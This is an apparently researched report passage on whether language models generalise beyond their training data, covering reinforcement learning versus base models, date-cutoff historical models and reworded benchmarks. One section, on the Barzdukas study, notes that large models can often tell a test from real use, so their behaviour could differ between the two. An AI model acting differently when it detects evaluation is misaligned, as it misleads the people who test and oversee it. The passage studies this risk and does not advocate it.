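Those models are now old, and accuracy probably collapses at a different level in newer ones. Altabaa and colleagues found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved most of their tasks at up to 128 items when it could reason in writing, although it still had trouble with binary addition and some other tasks. It did much better than the small transformers, and this is the strongest evidence here for the developers' side. But GPT-5's training data are secret and may include problems of that length, so its success doesn't demonstrate length generalisation. To answer the objection directly, someone would have to remove a kind of problem from a large model's pre-training data and then test the model on it, which none of these studies did.

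## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones

GPT-5 did much better on those tasks when it could reason in writing, and developers improve written reasoning largely through reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether this stage of training yields solutions that the base model (the model before this stage) could not reach, or only makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

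A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible answer, so researchers have to define which problems the base model could not solve. They choose a number of attempts and count a problem as solvable by the base model if at least one attempt succeeds.

### What training by reward can reinforce

In mathematics and programming, the reward r is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many researchers use a training method called GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, often eight, and attempt i gets the value

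A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes attempts with a positive value more likely and attempts with a negative value less likely. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, none of them differs from the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

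A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a 7.7% chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts. At once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 0.08%. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest that the rarity of such successes keeps the trained model close to the base model, because pre-training determines what the model tries, and most attempts that depart from what it learned there are nonsense and earn no reward. The argument is plausible but not decisive, because practice on problems the model sometimes solves might teach it a method that also works on problems it rarely or never solves.

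### Comparing models over many attempts

Yue and colleagues tested their view with pass@k, the measure used for the Codex results. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, so its pass@1 is 1%. The chance that 256 attempts at a problem all fail is 0.99^256, or 7.6%, so its pass@256 is about 92%. Now suppose that after reinforcement learning, the model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 60% at every k, which puts it far ahead with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 92 attempts.

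With 256 attempts per problem, training seems to have added nothing and to have left the model unable to solve some problems it solved before, although the single-attempt scores alone would suggest a large gain. A user who cannot check answers automatically would still prefer the trained model.

Guessing distorts this comparison. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random is right 0.1% of the time, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem, it would get the right answer at least once for 64% of them. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. For the AIME, they first removed the 12 of 30 problems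 that the base model could sometimes guess without any working. The base model had a sound solution for five of the six clear cases among the rest.

These checks are reassuring but small, and it is hard to judge whether reasoning is sound. One solution that Yue and colleagues print as an example of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors. The task is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four listed items. The base model sets up the right equation, but adds the ownership figures to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so it still gets the correct answer, 73.

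The choice of k can mislead in either direction. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts looks out of reach at k = 256, where the chance of a success is only 2.5%, but looks solved at k = 100,000. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution if k were astronomically large. They kept k at 1,024 or below in most tests.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

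Yue and colleagues compared published models trained with reinforcement learning against their base models, the same models before that training, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The models had up to 32 billion parameters, and the tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the mathematics tests, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. The programming results followed the same pattern and are harder to attribute to luck, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its checks by chance.

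The base models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models solved. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tracked its scores on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection.

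| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, the model kept improving on the practice problems but gained only about 3 points on new problems of the same kind, so most of the later improvement did not carry over. The number of practice problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell slightly throughout training.

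Reinforcement learning does not always lower pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. When Yue and colleagues compared six training methods, one called Reinforce++ left pass@256 slightly above the base model's on all three problem sets, though no method raised it by more than 1.2 points. Distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions from a stronger model, produced a larger gain. The distilled model stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts tested, but it learned its new problem-solving methods from the stronger model's solutions.

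*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) provides smaller-scale evidence that reinforcement learning draws out existing abilities. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing its most likely next token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With random sampling, the model solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average before reinforcement learning, and solved each of them within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from better answer formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

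These results count against treating a higher score after reinforcement learning as evidence of a new ability. They are weaker evidence on whether the model goes beyond its training data, because the studies compared it with the base model and didn't check whether the base model's rare successes resembled anything in its pre-training corpus. A correct solution that appears once in 256 attempts could be a partly memorised textbook example or a new combination of steps.

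### Learning to combine functions

Researchers who think reinforcement learning can add abilities object that Yue and colleagues tested kinds of problems that base models already handle well. On one of the tests, the base model's pass@256 was 96.2%, which left little room for improvement.

One reply was to train for longer. Liu, Diao and colleagues did this in their 2025 study ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) and concluded that it expands what a model can solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, note that ProRL's gains came on artificial reasoning tasks where base models do badly. ProRL therefore differed from the earlier study by Yue and colleagues in its tasks as well as its length of training, so comparing them does not show how much the longer training contributed.

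Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, controlled the skills more tightly. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names, such as func_16, so that a model could not work out from a name what a function did. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, in two stages:

1. The model saw each function's definition and wrote worked answers. The researchers kept the correct ones, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it had to learn what each name meant.
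2. The model practised by reinforcement learning on problems that showed only the names. Some models practised on single functions, others on one function applied to the output of another.

The test used functions that had not appeared in the second stage. The model that practised on single functions solved about 90% of single-function problems, but less than 25% of two-function problems and almost none with three or more. Practice on two-function problems raised accuracy on three-function problems from 5% to about 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%.

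To find out whether the problems or the training method made the difference, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the same model on its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems. It reached 15% with two functions and never more than 2.6% with three, while the model trained by reinforcement learning reached 64% and 27%. Part of the reason may be that this kind of fine-tuning only imitates successes, whereas reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely.

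A rise from 1% to 15% does not by itself refute the view that reinforcement learning draws out existing abilities, since a model that succeeds once in 100 tries on every problem will solve most of them in 256. Yuan and colleagues therefore also compared pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. On the harder combinations, the base model stayed near zero even with many attempts, and reinforcement learning raised its score substantially. On problems the base model already solved well, training mainly made success more frequent. They argue that averaging easy and hard problems hides this difference, and call the effect a "reranking illusion".

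This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add something, but the addition is narrow. The model already knew every function, and the researchers chose practice problems that required it to combine them. Accuracy also roughly halved with each extra function, so the model still had the familiar difficulty with longer problems. Yuan and colleagues suggest that Sun and colleagues saw so little improvement in OMEGA because the model had trained on each mathematical skill separately, without practice at combining them.

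Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, closed a remaining gap by also controlling the pre-training data. Their model first learned simple rules for rewriting symbols, then was trained by reinforcement learning on a reasoning task, with a reward only for the final answer. It solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct attempts again helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

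More evidence comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, their model could handle more numbers than in training and tree shapes it had not practised, but it remained weak on trees that branched mostly to the right. Tracking the shapes separates recombination from greater length, and it reveals weaknesses that pass@k would hide by averaging across shapes.

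*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems where solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, and the models could already solve many of the chains, so the gains show greater reliability but don't settle whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

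### When the model had no method to build on

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a less favourable result with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its problems use arithmetic with eleven numbers whose names are scrambled. Some ask for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards.

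The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on solutions that worked forwards, backwards or both, using problems with two to five steps. They then gave every copy the same reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps, and tested it on new problems of that length.

| Method in the fine-tuning solutions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
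| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The copy that had seen both methods learned which one suited each problem. The backwards-only copy reached 96% on problems that asked for the starting number, but stayed at 12% on the other kind. None of the copies discovered a method missing from the fine-tuning solutions. This fits the view that reinforcement learning draws out existing abilities, but the gains can still be large. Choosing between two known methods doubled the score on problems longer than any in the fine-tuning data.

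Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tried chains of three to five small problems. Although the model could solve the separate problems, reinforcement learning on these chains helped only if the fine-tuning data had included chains of two. They describe this as "in tension" with Yuan and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to combine skills during reinforcement learning.

The difference may come from how hard the first training problems were. Yuan and colleagues started with chains of two functions, which their model sometimes solved, so it could earn rewards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more, and a model that fails every attempt learns nothing under GRPO. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model was also much smaller, so this explanation is only a guess.

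### Problems just beyond the base model's reach

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty directly. They trained a model with 100 million parameters from scratch on program-generated arithmetic word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 operations. They then ran reinforcement learning on this base model separately for four ranges of difficulty: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 and 17–20 operations. The runs therefore differed only in their practice problems. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

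On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On problems with more than 10 operations, practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. It helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in either stage of training and on which the base model's pass@128 was near zero. The benefit disappeared when the practice problems were too easy or too hard. The route experiment had a similar pattern in ordinary fine-tuning, where slightly longer practice routes helped and much longer ones did harm.

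In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning the same and varied the pre-training. The problems came in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. When problems in the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model failed to solve them, even though half its reinforcement learning took place in that setting. When simple two-operation problems in the second setting made up 1% of the pre-training data, the model learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations.

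Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides studied different ranges of difficulty. Yue and colleagues used familiar kinds of problem, while Yuan and colleagues used combinations that were rare in the base model's training. Zhang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning adds abilities only if the base model learned the basic skills in pre-training, still has room to improve, and can occasionally solve the practice problems.

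This reconciles most of the results, but it fits Yue and colleagues' own training run only loosely. On their competition problems, the base model's pass@256 was under 70%, which left room to improve on nearly a third of the problems, yet reinforcement learning did not raise the score. Those problems may have been too hard to produce any reward, but the study did not sort them in a way that would show this. Zhang and colleagues' model is also tiny and handles only one kind of word problem. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models without access to their base models.

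When judging a developer's claim that a system goes beyond its training, the conditions under which reinforcement learning adds abilities matter more than which of the two views is right. Where the studies found real additions, the model already had the component skills and had practised on problems close to the tested ones. This supports the claim that a model can solve longer or newly combined problems of a kind it has practised, but it is not evidence that reinforcement learning can supply a missing component skill.

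### Transfer to other kinds of task

If a model learned a general ability to combine skills, that ability should also help in a field where it had not practised combining them. Yuan and colleagues tested this with the puzzle Countdown. They taught a model the puzzle's basic skills, then gave it reinforcement learning only on combinations of string functions. Its accuracy on Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty rose to 35%, without practice on combined Countdown problems. The improvement depended on the model learning the basic Countdown skills first.

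Transfer was weak when the new task required an unfamiliar skill. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models practised the basic operations for sorting items along a single dimension. This improved them only slightly at organising points in several dimensions, which also requires splitting the points along a chosen dimension. Training directly on the multi-dimensional task brought a much larger gain.

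Developers report transfer on a larger scale. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained models to predict how a computer environment responds to an action, such as what a terminal displays after a command. The training used more than 10 million interaction records and covered seven fields, including terminals, web search, software engineering and Android phones. It consisted of further pre-training, fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The team reports that learning to predict these responses also made models better at choosing actions, with gains on seven benchmarks.

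The finding is interesting because predicting a response and choosing an action are different tasks. But the Qwen team ran the tests itself, and its definition of training includes all three stages, so the gain may not come from reinforcement learning. The team also built its own prediction test from other developers' models' interactions with established benchmarks, and calls it "entirely out-of-distribution". The individual interactions may be new, but the test covers the same seven fields as the training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued more generally that developers let benchmarks guide their choice of training tasks, which would make gains on those benchmarks harder to interpret.

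### The same questions under another label

Training can also help on one set of tasks and harm another, even when both sets contain the same questions. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a 1-billion-parameter model and easy multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared with one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B".

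The researchers first fine-tuned the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. After this stage the model responded as each character about half the time, so its behaviour was a mixture:

P(response) = w · P_Alice(response) + (1 − w) · P_Bob(response)

with w close to 0.5. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labelled A. Alice sometimes earns a reward on these questions and Bob never does, so training pushed w towards 1. Accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions labelled B it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always responded as Alice, who refuses them. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

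The original model had answered 65% of the questions correctly before this training. Reinforcement learning on label A therefore mostly restored an ability the model already had. Someone who tested only with that label would see a gain of 23 percentage points and could easily mistake it for a new skill. Barzdukas and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when they replaced the labels with two different collections of questions.

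The researchers built the models to fail in this way. Barzdukas and colleagues present them as existence proofs, which show that such a failure is possible but not how often it occurs in ordinary training. Few developers would deliberately teach a model to refuse half its questions, but the mechanism could still matter in practice. Large models can often tell a test from real use, and that difference could have the same effect as the label.

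The result is a counterexample to the fourth step of the inference, that success on one test predicts success on other new problems. It also shows a limit of pass@k. Once the model almost always responds as Alice, repeated attempts at a question labelled B will rarely produce an answer, even though the model can answer the same question under the other label. Similarly, a base model that fails over many attempts may have the ability but seldom use it.

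## Models trained only on text from before a chosen date

The reinforcement learning studies compared trained models with their base models, but most could not establish what was already in the base model's training corpus. A cutoff date can avoid this problem for models trained on ordinary human writing. If every document in the corpus dates from before 1931, the corpus cannot contain the programming language Python, which appeared in 1991, and nobody has to search billions of tokens to confirm it. The second step of the inference, that the test lies outside the training data, then depends on the dates of the documents.

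A cutoff date before an invention guarantees only that the invention itself is absent from the training data. The ideas behind it may appear throughout the data, so two inventions from the same year can differ greatly in how far a model must go beyond its training data to produce them.

### The proposal to test for general relativity

The best-known test of this kind comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who described it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI). He added that present systems only solve what already exists, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind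 de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026). In an earlier version of the idea, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he also asked whether a system could invent Go instead of just playing it.

The historical models that exist so far are far too weak for a serious attempt, and researchers have mostly given them easier tests.

### Python for a model from 1930

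In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe what they believe is the largest historical model. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. That is 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Chinchilla. They chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using the same design and amount of computation so that the models differ only in their training text.

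The programming test used HumanEval, the benchmark on which Chen and colleagues had tested Codex, to compare pairs of historical and modern models of increasing scale. Each prompt included some randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and the score was pass@100. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, which were trained on web text that includes code, but the historical models' scores rose slowly and steadily with scale.

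All the correct answers were either simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding line and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but they stress that the ability is still far from notable.

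This reading is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. Ciphers that shift the alphabet are ancient, and any corpus of old books would explain that decoding reverses encoding. So only the notation was new, and the prompt gave examples of it. In 100 attempts, a model that copies the line and occasionally changes a symbol could also make the right change by luck. Comparing how often it made this change with how often it made equally small wrong ones would help to separate the two explanations. The rise with scale is similarly ambiguous, since a larger model may just be better at copying and adapting what is in its prompt. Still, applying an old idea in a notation that did not exist when the corpus was written is a modest kind of generalisation, and the model could not have done it by recalling a Python program unless later text had leaked into the corpus.

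### What the modern twin reveals about ordinary tests

On standard benchmarks, talkie does worse than its twin on average. The two are close on language understanding and working with numbers, and further apart on knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, the knowledge gap shrank by roughly half. Much of the gap in raw scores therefore came from facts that nobody could have known in 1930, rather than from a weaker model. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

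Style also affects the scores. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) started with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept only scenes with timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite some of them in older prose. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

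| Model | Timeless scenes, modern prose | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern, 2019) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie (cutoff 1930) | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM (cutoff 1913) | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 (cutoff 1900) | 32.3% | 36.0% |

The rewriting may have made the questions easier or harder, but a change in difficulty alone cannot explain why the modern models lost accuracy while two of the historical models gained it. The change for talkie was not statistically significant. Each group did better on prose closer to its training text, although the rewriting was meant to leave the task unchanged.

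### Prediction error before and after the cutoff

TypewriterLM, the model that Luo and colleagues built, has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, which it went through about 2.6 times. To check whether the cutoff had worked, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries and measured how improbable each model found the description and year of each event:

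bits per byte = −ln P(text) / (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

P(text) is the probability the model assigns to the whole passage. Dividing by the length in bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently.

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
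| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

TypewriterLM's increase of 0.369 bits per byte adds up to about 22 bits over a 60-byte description, which makes the text more than four million times less probable. The modern Llama model has the highest ratio, but that figure means little because only 38 of the events happened after its cutoff. The results by decade are more informative. Llama's error stays flat or falls slightly throughout the 20th century, while the historical models' errors rise around their cutoffs and stay higher.

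Levine and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested talkie on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Its error rose after 1930, most of all for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They hope to use such measurements to study how well models forecast, but so far the results mostly confirm that later text is rare in the corpus. Part of the rise comes from new names and vocabulary, and in the test by Luo and colleagues part may come from the unfamiliar year. A higher error therefore does not measure how well a model could reason about later events.

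### How later text gets in

A cutoff works only if the training texts are dated correctly, and some of talkie's were not. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model answered Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed laws from his New Deal. It did so even though Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could also produce information about Roosevelt. The 13-billion-parameter model could produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany too.

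Text from after the chosen date can get into the training data through ordinary editing and cataloguing. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface from 1960, and also mentions footnotes that editors added later and wrong dates in library catalogues. Luo and colleagues traced one leak to a catalogue's dates for journals and series. The recorded date may be the year the publication began, so the filter lets through every later volume. TypewriterLM correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, probably because its corpus included a later volume of a report on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model produced a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the researchers traced to a congressional journal that began in 1789.

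This error is especially worrying for the relativity test, because scientific journals also run for decades under one title. A single misdated volume from the 1920s could contain the theory, or at least numbers derived from it.

Luo and colleagues also tried to measure leakage by asking the models about 1,744 of the events. A modern model judged the answers, and its strict criterion required the correct year and at least one accurate detail that was not in the question. The version of TypewriterLM with the most instruction training met it for 0.1% of events after its cutoff, and talkie's chat version met it for 0.0%.

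Those rates are less reassuring when compared with recall of events before the cutoff, which was 6.2% for TypewriterLM and 34.5% for talkie. With recall that low, TypewriterLM will also fail to recall most leaked events. If it recalled them at the same rate as legitimate ones, a score of 0.1% would mean that about 1.6% of the later events were in its corpus. Since talkie scored 0.0% despite its answer about Roosevelt, a low score cannot rule out leaks.

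A model can also sound ignorant of later events when its training data included text about them. Someone asked talkie whether a second world war was coming, and the answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", although Levine and colleagues had found that the model contained some details of the Second World War. Larger models also retain rarer material, so a few stray documents matter more in the models that might be capable enough for a hard test. Luo and colleagues released their corpus, so outsiders can search it for such documents. Talkie's developers had not released theirs when the model came out, though Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, hoped that they would.

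### Modern models as teachers and judges

A base model only continues text, so developers must train it further to answer questions, and modern knowledge can enter at this stage too. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie to make the preferred ones more likely. On a separate set of prompts, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

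Levine and colleagues acknowledge that training with a modern judge shapes the model's behaviour in anachronistic ways. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. The influence could be more serious in a physics test, because a judge trained on texts about relativity may rate answers that lean towards the theory more highly, even without instructions to do so.

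Luo and colleagues used a stricter rule for their fine-tuning data. Every word of an answer had to come from the historical passage it was based on, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and a modern model helped to select the data. Testing the base model directly, by giving it a passage to continue, avoids any modern influence from fine-tuning.

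### Physics prompts and hindsight

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and a training cutoff chosen with early 20th-century physics in mind. *GPT-1905*, by mhla, describes a sister model of the same size, trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905, the year Einstein published his papers on special relativity and the photon. According to this description, the sister model has information about Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but none about special relativity or the photon.

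Luo and colleagues note that GPT-1900's chat version learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written freely, so any good answers it gave to physics questions would be hard to interpret. The wording of the prompts is a separate problem, which would remain even if the model had been trained on no text from after the cutoff date.

A tester might want to see whether a model trained on text up to 1900 can arrive at the idea of the photon. In 1902 Philipp Lenard showed that brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal but does not make them faster. The training text ends before that result, so the tester has to include it in the prompt. If the tester then asks what it implies about the nature of light, the question reveals which of thousands of experiments was decisive and that the accepted theory of light has a problem, both of which physicists of the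 time had to work out for themselves.

The grader also knows the answer, and can easily read too much into a vague reply. A model that says light consists of particles may be repeating Isaac Newton, who held that view two centuries earlier, or the many old books by his followers. A stricter grader would ask for the new part of Einstein's proposal, that the energy of each particle is proportional to the light's frequency, and for the electron speeds that follow from it. It would also help to include other puzzles of the period that turned out to have ordinary explanations, because a model that proposes a revolutionary theory for every puzzle has not discovered anything.

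Talkie's answer about a second world war has the same weakness, because a grader could count it as either a failed forecast or a remarkable one. The answer was no, followed by a warning about "inflammable materials" in Europe and a mention of China and Japan as a possible flashpoint.

### What success or failure on relativity would prove

No one has run Hassabis's test as he described it. The Ukrainian news report *Не знає про комп'ютери, але пише код* (РБК-Україна) says that researchers tried it with a model trained on text up to 1911, but Levine and colleagues only quote his question.

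Failure would prove little at present. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, talkie scored 55.8%, compared with 50.8% for GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and 77.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Its training text is also poor. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional scans of old texts was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and about 70% as efficient after simple cleaning. One scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has "Cit4" for "City", and errors are probably worse in equations. Newer transcription software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts. The corpora are also almost entirely English, while Einstein and many of his colleagues published in German, so a model could fail because its training data lacked the physics it was supposed to build on.

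Some of these explanations would not apply to larger models. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but it does not appear to have come out by October. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion would suit a model of 50 billion parameters, though a cutoff of 1911 would leave less text. Wilkowski (2026) writes in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* that there is still not enough ready-to-use historical data for really large models.

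Even a strong model could fail the test and still be able to generalise, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports a similar objection from Elon Musk, who argued that Einstein was so exceptional that the test defines superintelligence rather than general intelligence.

Success would be much more informative, but how informative depends on what the model produced. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and had used it to predict that the sun bends passing starlight. The mathematics of curved spaces was in print as well. A model that stated these ideas might only be repeating its corpus. The size of the bending separates the two theories:

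1911: angle = 2GM / (c²R), about 0.87 seconds of arc

1915: angle = 4GM / (c²R), about 1.75 seconds of arc

G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. The finished theory doubles the angle, and astronomers did not measure it until 1919, so a model trained on earlier text could not have adjusted its equations to fit the measurement. Mercury's orbit is a weaker check because its unexplained drift of about 43 seconds of arc per century was well known, and some astronomers had already proposed small changes to Newton's law to account for it.

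A model that derived the second formula from a clean corpus, without a leading prompt, would pass the first three steps of the inference more convincingly than any system tested this way so far. It would also have to choose the theory itself. If it wrote a thousand theories and a present-day physicist picked out the right one, the result would be a pass@1000 and would depend partly on the physicist's judgement.

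The fourth step would still depend on one famous problem. Levine and colleagues suggest other targets from after talkie's cutoff, including Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for photocopying. A long list of such discoveries, from small improvements to new theories, would show how far from its corpus a model can get before it fails. It would also give useful results for models that have no chance of finding relativity.

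## Reworded and newly written test questions

If a model's training data end in 1930, outsiders know it cannot have read anything written later. They know much less about what the leading commercial models have read, because the training data are secret, but they can still reword test questions or write new ones. If a model has only memorised the answers to a public test, it should do worse on new questions that need the same skill. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both.

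Testers make the new questions in several ways, and each time something other than memory could also lower the score.

| New questions | What a fall in score suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch to match an old test | The model memorised the old questions or trained closely for them | The new questions are harder |
| Old questions with new names and numbers | The model relied on details of the originals | The new numbers make the arithmetic harder |
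| Familiar wording that calls for a different solution | The model followed the usual pattern | The change is ambiguous or adds difficulty |
| Written after the model's training | The model had seen the older questions | The new questions cover new material or come in an awkward format |

### A test written to match GSM8K

By mid-2024, the best models' reported scores were above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a replacement called GSM1k at the data company Scale AI. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of steps, without help from language models. Other people then solved each new problem, and the team discarded it if the solver's answer differed from the writer's. After further checks,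 1,205 of 2,108 drafts remained.

The comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models whose training data are older than GSM8K, scored about the same on both tests.

The worst-affected models scored 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. But memorisation doesn't fully explain the scores of even the models that lost most, since Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved over half of the new problems.

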